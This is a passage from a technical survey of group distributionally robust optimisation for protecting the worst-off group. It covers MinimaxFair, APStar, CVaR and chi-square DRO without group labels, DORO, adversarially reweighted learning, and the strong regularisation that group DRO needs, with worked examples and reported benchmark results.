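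MinimaxFair returns the models from every round, not just the last, and picks one at random for each prediction. The two-group example shows why this can be necessary. Suppose the model must answer 0 or 1, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Any single model is then wrong about everyone in one of the groups. With a step size of 1, the best answer is 0 for the first three rounds, while B's weight is still the smaller, then 1 in the fourth, and it alternates after that. Over many rounds, the mixture of models approaches an error rate of 50% for each group, which is the best possible result for the worst-off group.

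Because of the random choice, two people with identical records may get different predictions. This might be acceptable when forecasting demand for bicycles but hard to defend to someone whose loan application was rejected.

If every refit is exact, MinimaxFair gets within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-group error after $\ln K / (2\epsilon^2)$ rounds, where $K$ is the number of groups and losses lie between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, that is about 139 rounds for two groups and about 600 for 20. Exact refitting is easy in linear regression, but in classification no efficient method can find the model with the fewest mistakes, so Diana and colleagues use logistic regression and update the group weights by log loss. The guarantee then covers log loss, not the error rate, although the two gave similar trade-offs in predicting which customers of a Portuguese bank would open a deposit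 account.

The groups may also overlap, as race and sex do. Each group's weight is divided equally among its members, and a person who belongs to several groups receives a share from each. For example, a Black woman's record gains weight when the model does badly on Black people and also when it does badly on women. Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, study the stricter aim of doing nearly as well on every overlapping group as the best reference model for that group alone.

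Martinez and colleagues use an algorithm called APStar, which returns a single classifier. It records the lowest worst-group risk found so far. In each round it finds the groups whose current risk is at least that high, moves the group weights part of the way towards an equal split among them, and refits the classifier. The weight changes shrink over the rounds but can grow again when a round finds a lower worst-group risk.

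In the two-group example, the first move covers half the distance to 1, raising B's weight from 0.10 to 0.55. The worst-group risk falls from 0.81 to 0.30, and A now has the higher risk. The next move lowers B's weight too far, to 0.37, and the one after that raises it to 0.525, where the worst-group risk is 0.28. Three refits achieve about as much as five did in the table, though the comparison depends on the step sizes.

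In simulations with three groups, Martinez and colleagues found APStar much faster than a multiplicative update like MinimaxFair's. Diana and colleagues object that APStar lacks a proof of convergence and relies on knowing the distributions the data came from. The second objection seems to apply to only one version of APStar, which estimates those distributions and combines them. The other trains a neural network directly on the weighted loss. When a model must give everyone a consistent prediction, APStar's output is more convenient, but MinimaxFair has the clearer guarantee.

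### When fixed weights would do the same job

All these algorithms end up training on reweighted data. If the loss is convex, one well-chosen set of weights would be enough.

In the two-group example, the right weights are one half each. Ordinary training with those weights minimises $0.5t^2 + 0.5(1-t)^2$, which gives $t = 0.5$, the same answer as group DRO. This model's worst-group risk is 0.25, and no model can do better, because the worst-group risk is always at least the evenly weighted average of the two risks, which is never below 0.25.

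Sagawa and colleagues show that such weights exist for any convex and continuous loss if the parameters lie in a closed and bounded convex set. The expected loss is convex in the parameters and linear in the mixture weights, so by the minimax theorem it comes out the same whether one first chooses the model and then the worst mixture for it, or first the mixture and then the best model for it. The weights come from the mixture for which even the best model has the highest expected loss.

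Finding the right group weights is harder. Many developers balance the data so that each group counts equally. This works in the example only because the two groups are equally hard to predict. Suppose A's labels instead scatter around 0 with a variance of 0.2, so that A's risk is $t^2 + 0.2$. Balancing still gives $t = 0.5$, with risks of 0.45 for A and 0.25 for B. Group DRO gives $t = 0.4$, which corresponds to a weight of 0.4 on B, and a risk of 0.36 for both groups.

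Balancing can also fail to help the worst-off group on real data. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They grouped the pairs by the correct answer and by whether the second sentence contained a negation such as "never". Worst-group accuracy was 66.4% with ERM, 64.8% with balancing and 77.7% with group DRO. Balancing seems to have put so much emphasis on the rarest group that accuracy on others fell sharply. A different fixed weighting might have worked, but the developer would have had to find it.

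For non-convex losses, there may be no weights that make reweighted training give the same model as group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points and one parameter. One setting of the parameter fits the first point well but has a loss of 1.0 on the second, and another does the reverse. An intermediate setting has a loss of 0.6 on both. Suppose the loss on the well-fitted point is 0, and the weights on the two points are $w$ and $1-w$. The extreme settings then have weighted losses of $1-w$ and $w$, one of which is always 0.5 or less, while the intermediate setting always has a weighted loss of 0.6. Reweighted training therefore always gives an extreme setting, with a worst-case loss of 1.0, while group DRO gives the intermediate one.

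A random choice between the two extremes would do better still, with an expected loss of 0.5 on each point. Both extremes minimise the same evenly weighted loss, so allowing random mixtures of models restores the link between DRO and reweighting. For the same reason, MinimaxFair can in theory handle non-convex problems if each weighted problem can be solved exactly.

It is less clear how much the counterexample matters for neural networks. Martinez and colleagues point out that a loss such as log loss can be convex in a network's predictions even though it is non-convex in the network's parameters. With such a loss, if the family of networks includes the average of any two of its members, every model on the Pareto front minimises some fixed weighted sum of the group risks. Very large networks nearly meet this condition, so suitable weights should exist, although ordinary training may not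 find the model that minimises the weighted loss.

Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, similarly conclude that running a group DRO algorithm differs little in practice from minimising the average loss on a well-chosen mixture of the groups. On this view, the main benefit of group DRO is that it finds the mixture automatically. They prove that at any local minimum of the group DRO objective, some weighted average of the group losses has zero slope, though the point need not be a minimum of that average. With two groups, for example, one loss may rise as a parameter increases while the other falls. If both curves bend downwards where they cross, the crossing point is a local minimum of the higher loss but a local maximum of the weighted average. Algorithms that alternate between updating the group weights and taking gradient steps, such as that of Sagawa and colleagues,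 would move away from it. Słowik and Bottou think this rarely happens in large networks, because the loss along their training paths is nearly flat in most directions and curves upwards in a few.

Conversely, any model that minimises a fixed weighted average solves a DRO problem in which the developer first subtracts a constant from each group's risk. In the two-group example, subtracting 0.01 from A's risk and 0.81 from B's makes the worst-case objective lowest at $t = 0.1$, the ERM solution. A developer who chooses ERM in effect treats a risk of 0.81 for B as no worse than a risk of 0.01 for A.

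### Allowing for change within groups

Group DRO protects against changes in the mix of groups, but it assumes that the training examples from each group represent that group accurately. A few dozen examples probably don't, and the people a model serves may also change over time. Two papers from 2025 therefore enlarge the uncertainty set so that each group's own distribution can also shift.

Both measure the movement with a Wasserstein distance, which is how far the data points would have to shift to turn one distribution into another. A set of distributions based on this distance can include people unlike anyone in the training data, whereas many other distances only allow the existing examples to count for more or less.

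In the two-group example, suppose that B has so few records that its true label could be up to 0.2 away from 1, while A's label is certain. The worst-case label for B is now 1.2, and the best prediction makes $t^2$ equal to $(1.2 - t)^2$, which gives $t = 0.6$. If B's label is 1.2, both groups have a risk of 0.36, whereas plain group DRO would have left B with 0.49. If B's label is 1, B has a risk of 0.16, but A has a risk of 0.36 instead of the 0.25 it would have had under plain group DRO.

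Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, let each example move by up to $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$, where $n_g$ is the size of its group, so examples in smaller groups can move further. They measure movement in the network's last internal layer, because small changes there are more likely to be meaningful than small changes to individual pixels. Before each weight update, their algorithm moves each example one gradient step in the direction that raises its loss, then pulls it back to the limit if it has gone too far. The rest of the method follows Sagawa and colleagues.

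To test the method, Jo and colleagues changed the smallest group between training and testing. In the CelebA photographs, where the task was to recognise blond hair, the training images of blond men included only men without glasses, and the test images only men with them. Worst-group accuracy was 59.8% with group DRO and 72.1% with the new method, while average accuracy fell from 92.4% to 91.3%. On two other datasets altered in similar ways, the gains were smaller, at 6 points for coloured digits and 2 points for pictures of birds. On the original versions of all three datasets, the new method was only 0.2 to 1.1 points ahead of group DRO, so almost all of its benefit appeared under the shifts the researchers had introduced.

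Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, search during training for the altered version of each example that maximises the loss minus a penalty proportional to the distance moved. This penalty replaces a fixed limit on the distance. The search takes 100 gradient steps per example in every round, so it needs far more computation than the single step of Jo and colleagues.

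Konti and colleagues tested their method on the Adult census data, with six groups that combined race (white, Black or other) with whether the person earned more than $50,000. The training data contained equal numbers at every level of education, while the test data kept the original proportions. Over ten runs, worst-group accuracy averaged 8% with ERM, 56% with group DRO and 61% with the new method, but individual runs varied by about as much as the gap between group DRO and the new method. When they made the education mix of the test data more extreme, worst-group accuracy was only 40 to 45% with group DRO and 60 to 63% with the new method. However, they reported each method at its best-performing setting, which favours methods that have a setting to tune.

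## Training for the worst-off group when group labels are missing

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and developers often have no such labels. US credit rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex, except where they need the information to test compliance with fair-lending rules (Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues, 2020, *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*). European data-protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin and religion, and people may decline to give such details even when a company can legally ask. Wang and colleagues cite a figure that only 14% of teenagers share a complete profile on Meta. A company that builds a speech recogniser may not even know which groups of speakers to ask about.

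One remedy is to guess the missing labels. Kenfack and colleagues train a classifier on a separate dataset that records group membership, then use its guesses to train a fairer model on the main data. Training with guessed labels still reduced unfairness, but it lowered accuracy more than training with true labels did. The results improved when the researchers applied the fairness constraint only to people whose group the classifier could predict with confidence. This approach requires a dataset with group labels and a list of groups to protect. Worst-case training needs neither if the developer supplies a single number, $\alpha$, the smallest share of the population that a protected group might make up.

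### Guarding against every group above a minimum size

Suppose that every group worth protecting makes up at least 10% of the population. The developer can't tell who belongs to which group, but no such group can have a higher average loss than the 10% of people with the highest losses. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses.

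To derive the bound, let $P$ be the whole population and $P_g$ the population of a group with share $\gamma_g \ge \alpha$. Since the group is part of $P$, any kind of person can be at most $1/\gamma_g$ times as common in the group as in the population:

$$w = \frac{dP_g}{dP} \le \frac{1}{\gamma_g} \le \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

The group risk is the weighted average $R_g = \mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]$, in which the weights lie between 0 and $1/\alpha$ and average 1. The highest value that any such weights can produce comes from putting the full $1/\alpha$ on the worst $\alpha$ of losses and zero on the rest, which gives CVaR. Therefore

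$$R_g \le \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \quad \text{for every group with } \gamma_g \ge \alpha$$

The bound is exact in the two-group example, where a model gives everyone the same prediction and group B is 10% of the population. Under ERM, the loss is 0.81 for everyone in B and 0.01 for everyone in A. The worst 10% of losses are therefore B's, and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ equals B's risk of 0.81. Minimising this CVaR gives a prediction of 0.5, the same as group DRO, without using group labels. If the developer sets $\alpha$ to 0.3, the prediction falls to a third and B's risk is 0.44. At $\alpha = 1$, CVaR averages the loss over all examples, so the method is ERM.

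For training, a second formula for CVaR is more convenient:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell - \eta)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here $(\ell-\eta)_+$ is the amount by which a loss exceeds the threshold $\eta$, or zero if it does not. The best threshold is the loss that separates the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the highest losses from the rest. Only examples with losses above it influence the model, and they all have the same weight.

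A developer who can't record group membership may still be able to estimate $\alpha$. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, suggest a survey in which each respondent tosses a coin. On tails they state their sex truthfully. On heads they toss again and answer "female" for heads and "male" for tails. If the share of women is $\alpha$, the expected share of "female" answers is $\tfrac{3}{4}\alpha + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-\alpha)$. If 30% answer "female", the estimate of $\alpha$ is therefore 0.1. No single answer reveals the respondent's sex, but the coin tosses add noise. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.03.

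### The chi-square version

Hashimoto and colleagues use a different uncertainty set, containing every population $Q$ within a chi-square distance $r$ of the training population:

$$D(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\Big(\frac{dQ}{dP} - 1\Big)^2\Big] \le r$$

The radius has to be large enough for the set to include every group with a share of at least $\alpha$. Because $w$ averages 1 and never exceeds $1/\alpha$,

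$$\mathbb{E}_P[(w-1)^2] = \mathbb{E}_P[w^2] - 1 \le \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[w] - 1 = \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1$$

A group of share $\alpha$ whose members are unlike anyone else in the data lies at exactly this distance, so no smaller radius would cover it. The paper instead uses the radius $(1/\alpha - 1)^2$, which comes from assuming that $w$ is never further from 1 than $1/\alpha - 1$. That assumption fails for groups larger than half the population. At a share of 60%, the formula gives a radius of 0.44, but the group can be 0.67 away. For smaller groups the formula is valid but gives a larger radius than necessary. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it gives 81 instead of 9, and a radius of 81 covers every group down to 1.2% of the population. A developer who asks for protection of groups above 10% therefore also trains for much smaller ones, which probably reduces accuracy.

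The worst case over this set also has a threshold formula:

$$\max_{D(Q\|P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\sqrt{1+r}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\ell-\eta)_+^2\big]} + \eta\Big\}$$

The right-hand side is an upper limit because any $Q$ in the set, with weights $w$, has an expected loss of at most $\eta + \mathbb{E}_P[w(\ell-\eta)_+]$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]}$ times the other square root in the formula, and $\mathbb{E}_P[w^2]$ is at most $1+r$. A duality theorem shows that, at the best $\eta$, the limit equals the largest expected loss over the set. The constant in the paper is $\sqrt{2r+1}$, which would be right if the definition of the distance included a factor of one half.

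As with CVaR, examples with losses below $\eta$ have no influence. The others are weighted in the gradient in proportion to how far their loss exceeds $\eta$. With a threshold of 0.5, an example with a loss of 2.5 counts four times as much as one with a loss of 1. The chi-square worst case is never below CVaR at the same $\alpha$, because the worst $\alpha$ of examples is a population within the radius. Hashimoto and colleagues nevertheless chose the chi-square set because it is easy to optimise and beat similar sets in their tests. In practice they fix $\eta$, train a model to minimise the average of $(\ell-\eta)_+^2$, and repeat with other thresholds. If the loss is convex, a binary search finds the best threshold.

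### Retraining on the users who stay

The method was originally meant to stop a service from gradually driving away a minority of its users, a decline that small random differences can start. Suppose half of a service's users would like a prediction of 1 and half would like −1, the loss is squared, and a user with loss $\ell$ stays for the next round with probability $e^{-\ell}$. Equal numbers of new users join each group in every round. While the groups are equal, ERM predicts 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and 37% of users stay. If one group is 1% above its balanced size and the other 1% below, the prediction moves 0.01 towards the larger group. Its members then stay slightly more often because their loss is lower, so the imbalance grows to 1.1% in the next round and at first keeps growing by about a tenth per round. Worst-case training would keep the prediction at 0, so both groups would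 stay at the same rate and the imbalance would shrink to 0.37% in the next round.

In the simulation in which repeated ERM lost nearly all of one group, a classifier that suited both groups existed, but the best classifier for one was no better than chance for the other. ERM's accuracy on the shrinking group fell sharply after about 300 rounds in most runs. Hashimoto and colleagues found that DRO kept it at about 80% throughout, and at 75% even when that group made up 1% of the data. They also prove that no group's share falls below $\alpha$ if the worst-case risk stays under a certain limit in every round. They concede that this limit is hard to check in practice because it depends on how users react to errors.

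They also tested autocomplete, which suggests the next word as a person types, with human users. They trained simple language models that predict each word from the one before it, using 366,361 tweets that an earlier study had sorted into African American and Standard American English. They built ten systems, one for each combination of five dialect mixes and two training objectives. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 1,000 workers each retyped ten tweets in one dialect with suggestions from one system, then rated their satisfaction and said whether they would use it again. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the numbers of users would change.

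For African American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 out of 5 with ERM to 4.0 with DRO, and retention rose from 0.7 to 0.85. Both measures were slightly lower with DRO for Standard American English. The workers' comments suggest they valued help with slang more than with common words. This evidence is encouraging, but nobody used the systems over time, and the workers retyped assigned tweets instead of writing in their own dialect.

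### When the bound says nothing about groups

If a classifier is wrong about 10% of the people in every group, its worst-group error is 0.1. With a loss of 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the worst 10% of cases are all mistakes, so CVaR at 0.1, the average loss over those cases, is 1.0, the highest possible value. As a bound on worst-group error, this is true but useless, because it allows for a group made up entirely of people the model gets wrong.

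Minimising CVaR can also select the less fair of two classifiers. With zero-one loss, CVaR at level $\alpha$ equals the average error divided by $\alpha$, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose one classifier errs on 2% of a group that makes up 90% of the population and on 50% of everyone else, while another errs on 8% of both groups. Their average errors are 6.8% and 8%, so their CVaRs at $\alpha = 0.1$ are 0.68 and 0.80. Minimising CVaR therefore selects the first classifier, although its worst-group error is 50% and the second's is 8%.

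Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that worst-case error ranks classifiers exactly as average error does, as long as the worst-case error is below 1. The result holds for a broad family of uncertainty sets that includes the chi-square set. A developer who uses worst-case error to choose between models therefore chooses the one with the best average accuracy.

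In practice, developers train classifiers with a smoother loss, such as log loss, which distinguishes a near miss from a confident mistake. Even then, Hu and colleagues show that training a two-class model for the worst case amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises the largest errors more. With unlimited data and a fully flexible model, the trained model makes the same decisions as the most accurate classifier for the training population. So for classification, DRO without group labels can help only when the model is too simple, or there is too little data, to reach that classifier. This objection is much weaker for regression, where developers usually train and test with the same loss.

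Their remedy is to have the developer define the groups. On the Adult census data, they treated people above and below the income threshold as two groups and measured error on the worst mix of the two within a fixed distance of the original mix. That error was 30.4% with both ERM and label-free DRO, and 19.1% with DRO over the known groups. DRO over the known groups had an average error of 18.7%, compared with 15.3% for ERM. In ten of twelve such comparisons, label-free DRO did no better than ERM on the worst mix.

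Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is close when people within a group have similar losses, but loose when a group that does well on average contains a few people with very high losses. This looseness is one reason they warn against high-stakes uses.

### Outliers and wrong labels

A mislabelled example has a high loss when the model predicts its true label. If 5% of labels are wrong, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the model predicts every true label, half of the 10% of examples with the highest loss will be mislabelled. Training on CVaR then pushes the model to fit the wrong labels.

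In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) trained models on the COMPAS reoffending data using CVaR and chi-square DRO. Both methods were less accurate than ERM, on average and for the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. The researchers then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, in five rounds of fitting an ERM model and discarding the 200 examples with the highest losses. On the remaining data, both DRO methods trained smoothly and performed well. When the researchers flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, performance fell slightly for ERM and sharply for DRO. The removal step can't distinguish bad records from people who are hard to predict, so some of the improvement may have come from dropping the people DRO is meant to help. The label-flipping test avoids this problem because it adds errors at random.

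DORO discards a small fraction of the highest losses in each batch and applies CVaR or chi-square DRO to the rest. On the CelebA blond-hair task, CVaR raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 53.9% to 66.4%, but average accuracy fell from 95.0% to 82.8%. With trimming, worst-group accuracy reached 72.2%. In classifying online comments as toxic or not, CVaR lowered average accuracy from 92.0% to 89.1% without helping the worst group. Trimming raised worst-group accuracy from 64.6% to 68.0%, with average accuracy at 90.5%.

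These figures overstate how well the methods work without group labels, because Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and the final model by worst-group accuracy on validation data that had those labels. They found no satisfactory way to choose without them. Trimming may also remove the group that needs protection. The smallest CelebA group made up about 0.8% of the images, and the best results came from discarding 0.5% of each batch. Discarding much more reduced worst-group accuracy.

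The theoretical support for DORO is limited. Zhai and colleagues prove that a small trimmed risk keeps worst-group risk small, but their bound includes a term that grows as groups get smaller. With 1% outliers and $\alpha = 0.1$, that term is about three times the root-mean-square loss, too large for the bound to give much reassurance. According to *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025), the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even at estimating the mean of contaminated data.

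### Looking for errors with a pattern

Real groups usually differ from random errors in that their members have something in common. Lahoti and colleagues use this in adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), which trains two models against each other. The learner makes the predictions. The adversary sees each person's features and true label and outputs a score $f_i$ between 0 and 1, which becomes a weight on that person's loss:

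$$\lambda_i = 1 + n\,\frac{f_i}{\sum_j f_j}$$

The adversary adjusts its scores to raise the learner's weighted loss, and the learner adjusts to lower it. Every example keeps a weight of at least 1, so none drops out of training. A simple adversary works best. A linear adversary can raise the weight of everyone in a region, such as people with few years of schooling and high incomes, but can't single out mislabelled individuals scattered across the data.

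Lahoti and colleagues compared ARL with ERM and the chi-square method on Adult, COMPAS and a set of law-school records. They chose the settings by average AUC, without using group labels. The table shows the average AUC and the lowest AUC of any race or sex group. The chi-square figures are for the better of the two versions they ran.

| Data | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Chi-square DRO, average | Chi-square DRO, worst group | ARL, average | ARL, worst group |
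|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.907 | 0.881 |
| Law school | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.823 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS | 0.748 | 0.674 | 0.699 | 0.616 | 0.743 | 0.658 |

On two of the datasets, ARL improved both columns, without losing accuracy. On COMPAS it was slightly worse than ERM on both. One explanation is that groups are harder to recognise in the COMPAS data. A linear model could predict race from the features and labels with an accuracy of 0.90 on Adult and 0.94 on the law-school data, but only 0.61 on COMPAS. These numbers overstate the difference, since most people in the first two datasets are white and always guessing "white" would also score well. Wrong labels in the COMPAS data are another likely cause.

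Wrong labels can also hurt ARL. When Lahoti and colleagues randomly flipped labels in the Adult data, ARL did about as well as chi-square DRO with $\alpha = 0.2$ until a fifth of the labels were wrong. Beyond that, DRO deteriorated sharply, which makes sense because wrong labels alone could then fill its worst 20%. Weighting people by the inverse of their group's share, which requires group labels, did worse than ARL on Adult (worst-group AUC 0.876) but better on COMPAS (0.679).

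Blind Pareto Fairness, a later method by Martinez and colleagues, keeps the minimum share $\alpha$ but also guarantees every example a minimum weight. CVaR gives no weight to the $1-\alpha$ of examples with the lowest losses, so training does not directly improve predictions for them. Li and colleagues argue that a high loss is a poor guide to whether an example is useful. Their method, intrinsic reweighting, computes the gradient that would lower the average loss of the worst $\alpha$ of examples. It then weights each example by how closely its own gradient points in the same direction, and ignores examples whose gradients point the opposite way. An example with a low loss can therefore receive a high weight if learning from it also helps the worst-off. Computing a separate gradient for every example takes a lot of computation, so for the CelebA network the researchers used only the last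 few layers.

The next table gives their results as average and worst-group accuracy, in percent. Each method that trains without group labels used the true share of the smallest group as $\alpha$. The last column shows Minimax Pareto Fairness, which trains on the true groups.

| Data | CVaR | Blind Pareto Fairness | Intrinsic reweighting | Minimax Pareto Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 75.1 / 69.9 | 82.1 / 76.9 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 85.3 / 81.2 |
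| Law school | 75.0 / 57.1 | 87.0 / 75.9 | 87.2 / 77.4 | 88.3 / 78.7 |
| COMPAS | 53.4 / 48.8 | 59.9 / 56.4 | 66.3 / 64.6 | 66.4 / 63.9 |
| CelebA | 69.0 / 64.8 | 92.9 / 90.3 | 92.4 / 91.1 | 92.9 / 91.6 |

Intrinsic reweighting comes within about 1.5 points of the method with true groups on every measure. Li and colleagues did not include ERM, so their comparison can't show how much average accuracy any of these methods loses relative to standard training. The CVaR results look like a failure of tuning. About 77% of people in the Adult data earn less than the threshold, so predicting a low income for everyone would beat CVaR's average accuracy of 75.1%. On COMPAS, CVaR averaged 68.5% in the experiments of Zhai and colleagues and 53.4% here. The groups and data splits differ, but the most likely reason is that Zhai and colleagues searched for the best $\alpha$, while Li and colleagues fixed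 it at the smallest group's share, 9.5%. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues found that the best $\alpha$ was far larger than the smallest group's true share.

Sometimes a developer has demographic data but doesn't know which combinations of age, income and race matter. *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns the groups. One network uses the sensitive attributes to divide each person's membership among several hidden groups. For each hidden group, another network predicts the outcome from the other features. The final prediction is the average of these, weighted by the person's membership in each group. The training loss is 95% average loss and 5% loss on the worst hidden group.

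On three regression datasets, the new method had lower worst-group and average squared error than ARL. On the law-school data, its average error was 0.720 against 0.736 for ARL, and its worst-group error was 0.813 against 0.829. But ARL did not use the sensitive attributes, and an ordinary network that did was nearly as good as the new method, with errors of 0.720 and 0.818. Compared with that network, the best version of the new method reduced worst-group error by 5% on the community crime data and did slightly worse on census data. A simpler linear version reduced worst-group error by 11% in simulations with four hidden groups, but on the real datasets it sometimes failed to converge or learned nearly the same model for every group. The version that worked also needs each new person's sensitive attributes to make a prediction, so a lender could not use it where the law forbids them as inputs.

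## Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

The methods so far, with or without group labels, give more weight to training examples with high losses. A large neural network can fit its training data so closely that no high losses remain. Group DRO may then produce a model no better for the worst-served group than ERM would. Penalties on the gap between groups failed for the same reason in the image classifiers of Zietlow and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO could avoid this problem if they regularised the network far more strongly than usual.

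### When every group has zero training loss

The risk of a group is its average loss on the training examples plus its generalisation gap, the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data:

$$R_g(\theta) = \hat{R}_g(\theta) + \delta_g(\theta)$$

Group DRO can only minimise the highest training risk $\hat{R}_g$, because the developer has no other data to train on. If the network fits everyone in the training data, every $\hat{R}_g$ is close to zero, and the highest group risk is roughly the highest $\delta_g$, which the training objective does not contain. The algorithm also stops updating when the loss $\ell$ is zero, because each step then multiplies a group's weight by $e^{\eta_q \ell} = 1$, and the gradient of the loss is zero whatever the weight.

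This problem arises in overparameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every training example, including the mislabelled and unusual ones. Simple models, such as the linear classifiers that Diana and colleagues fitted to the COMPAS data, rarely have it because they still make many training errors in every group.

### Birds, faces and sentences

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO on three datasets that contain a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps predict the label in most training examples but fails in some groups. For the Waterbirds dataset, they cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, so a network can do well by recognising the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

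On CelebA's blond-hair task, the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. On MultiNLI, the smallest group is sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first but contains a negation, with 1,521 of 206,175 pairs. The researchers fine-tuned ResNet-50 for the images and BERT, a language model, for the sentences, both pretrained on large general datasets.

"Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts" tests two kinds of regularisation, an $\ell_2$ penalty and early stopping. The penalty adds $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameter values. The usual $\lambda$ for ResNet-50 is 0.0001, and the paper raises it to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. With early stopping, the image networks make one pass through the data instead of 300 (Waterbirds) or 50 (CelebA), and BERT makes three instead of 20. The table gives accuracy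 on new data, in percent.

| Data | Regularisation | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Default | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | Default | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
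| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | Default | 82.5 | 82.0 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 | 81.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With default settings, ERM and group DRO both classified at least 99% of the training examples in every group correctly. On CelebA, group DRO had no better test accuracy than ERM for the worst group. Waterbirds is a partial exception, because group DRO was already 17 points ahead there.

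Regularisation alone did not help the worst group, and it made ERM considerably worse on both image datasets. ERM minimises the average loss, which is lowest when a network that can't fit every training example makes its errors on a small group. With the strong penalty, ERM's accuracy on the worst group's training images was 36% on Waterbirds and 40% on CelebA, while group DRO's was 97.5% and 93.4%. Most of group DRO's accuracy carried over to new images because the penalty had also narrowed the generalisation gaps. Regularisation therefore forces a trade-off in how well the model fits different groups, and group DRO favours the worst-served group.

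The kind of regularisation matters too. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven penalty strengths on MultiNLI, from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or worse than it was without a penalty, so only early stopping helped.

To measure the loss of accuracy more fairly, they also tuned the penalty and stopping point for both methods. Compared with ERM, group DRO then lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5% on Waterbirds, from 94.9% to 92.9% on CelebA, and from 82.8% to 81.4% on MultiNLI. It raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA, and by about 11 points on MultiNLI. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the small group matters. Among a thousand photographs with the same mix as the CelebA training data, eight or nine would show blond men. Group DRO would label three or four more of them correctly than ERM, but make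 about 20 more mistakes overall.

These searches relied on having enough validation examples from the smallest group. For Waterbirds, the researchers built a validation set in which each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, and they warn that tuning on a set as skewed as the training data would be harder and noisier. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested group DRO and several other corrections on image datasets with very few minority examples in either the training or the validation data. The shortage made their choice of settings unreliable. If a group has only ten validation images, a single image changes that group's measured accuracy by ten percentage points.

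### Group adjustments

Even a strongly regularised network generalises less well to small groups. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, group DRO's accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, and only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of each group's generalisation gap to its training loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_g \Big\{ \hat{R}_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}} \Big\}$$

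Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group $g$, and $C$ is a constant that the developer chooses by validation. The square root comes from statistical bounds on overfitting, which typically shrink at this rate as the sample grows. The added terms change which group counts as the worst in group DRO, but they would have no effect in ERM, because adding a fixed number to the average loss does not change which model minimises it.

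On Waterbirds, the best value was $C = 2$, which adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to the loss of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Of these two groups, training therefore prioritises the waterbirds until their training loss is 0.23 lower than that of the landbirds. With $C = 4$, the adjustment was too large, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Landbirds on land are 73% of the training data and waterbirds on land about 1%, so a small loss among the landbirds can outweigh a large improvement among the waterbirds in the average. On CelebA, the generalisation gaps were more alike and the adjustment made less difference, raising worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8% and lowering average accuracy by 0.1 points.

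### Why the weights stop mattering

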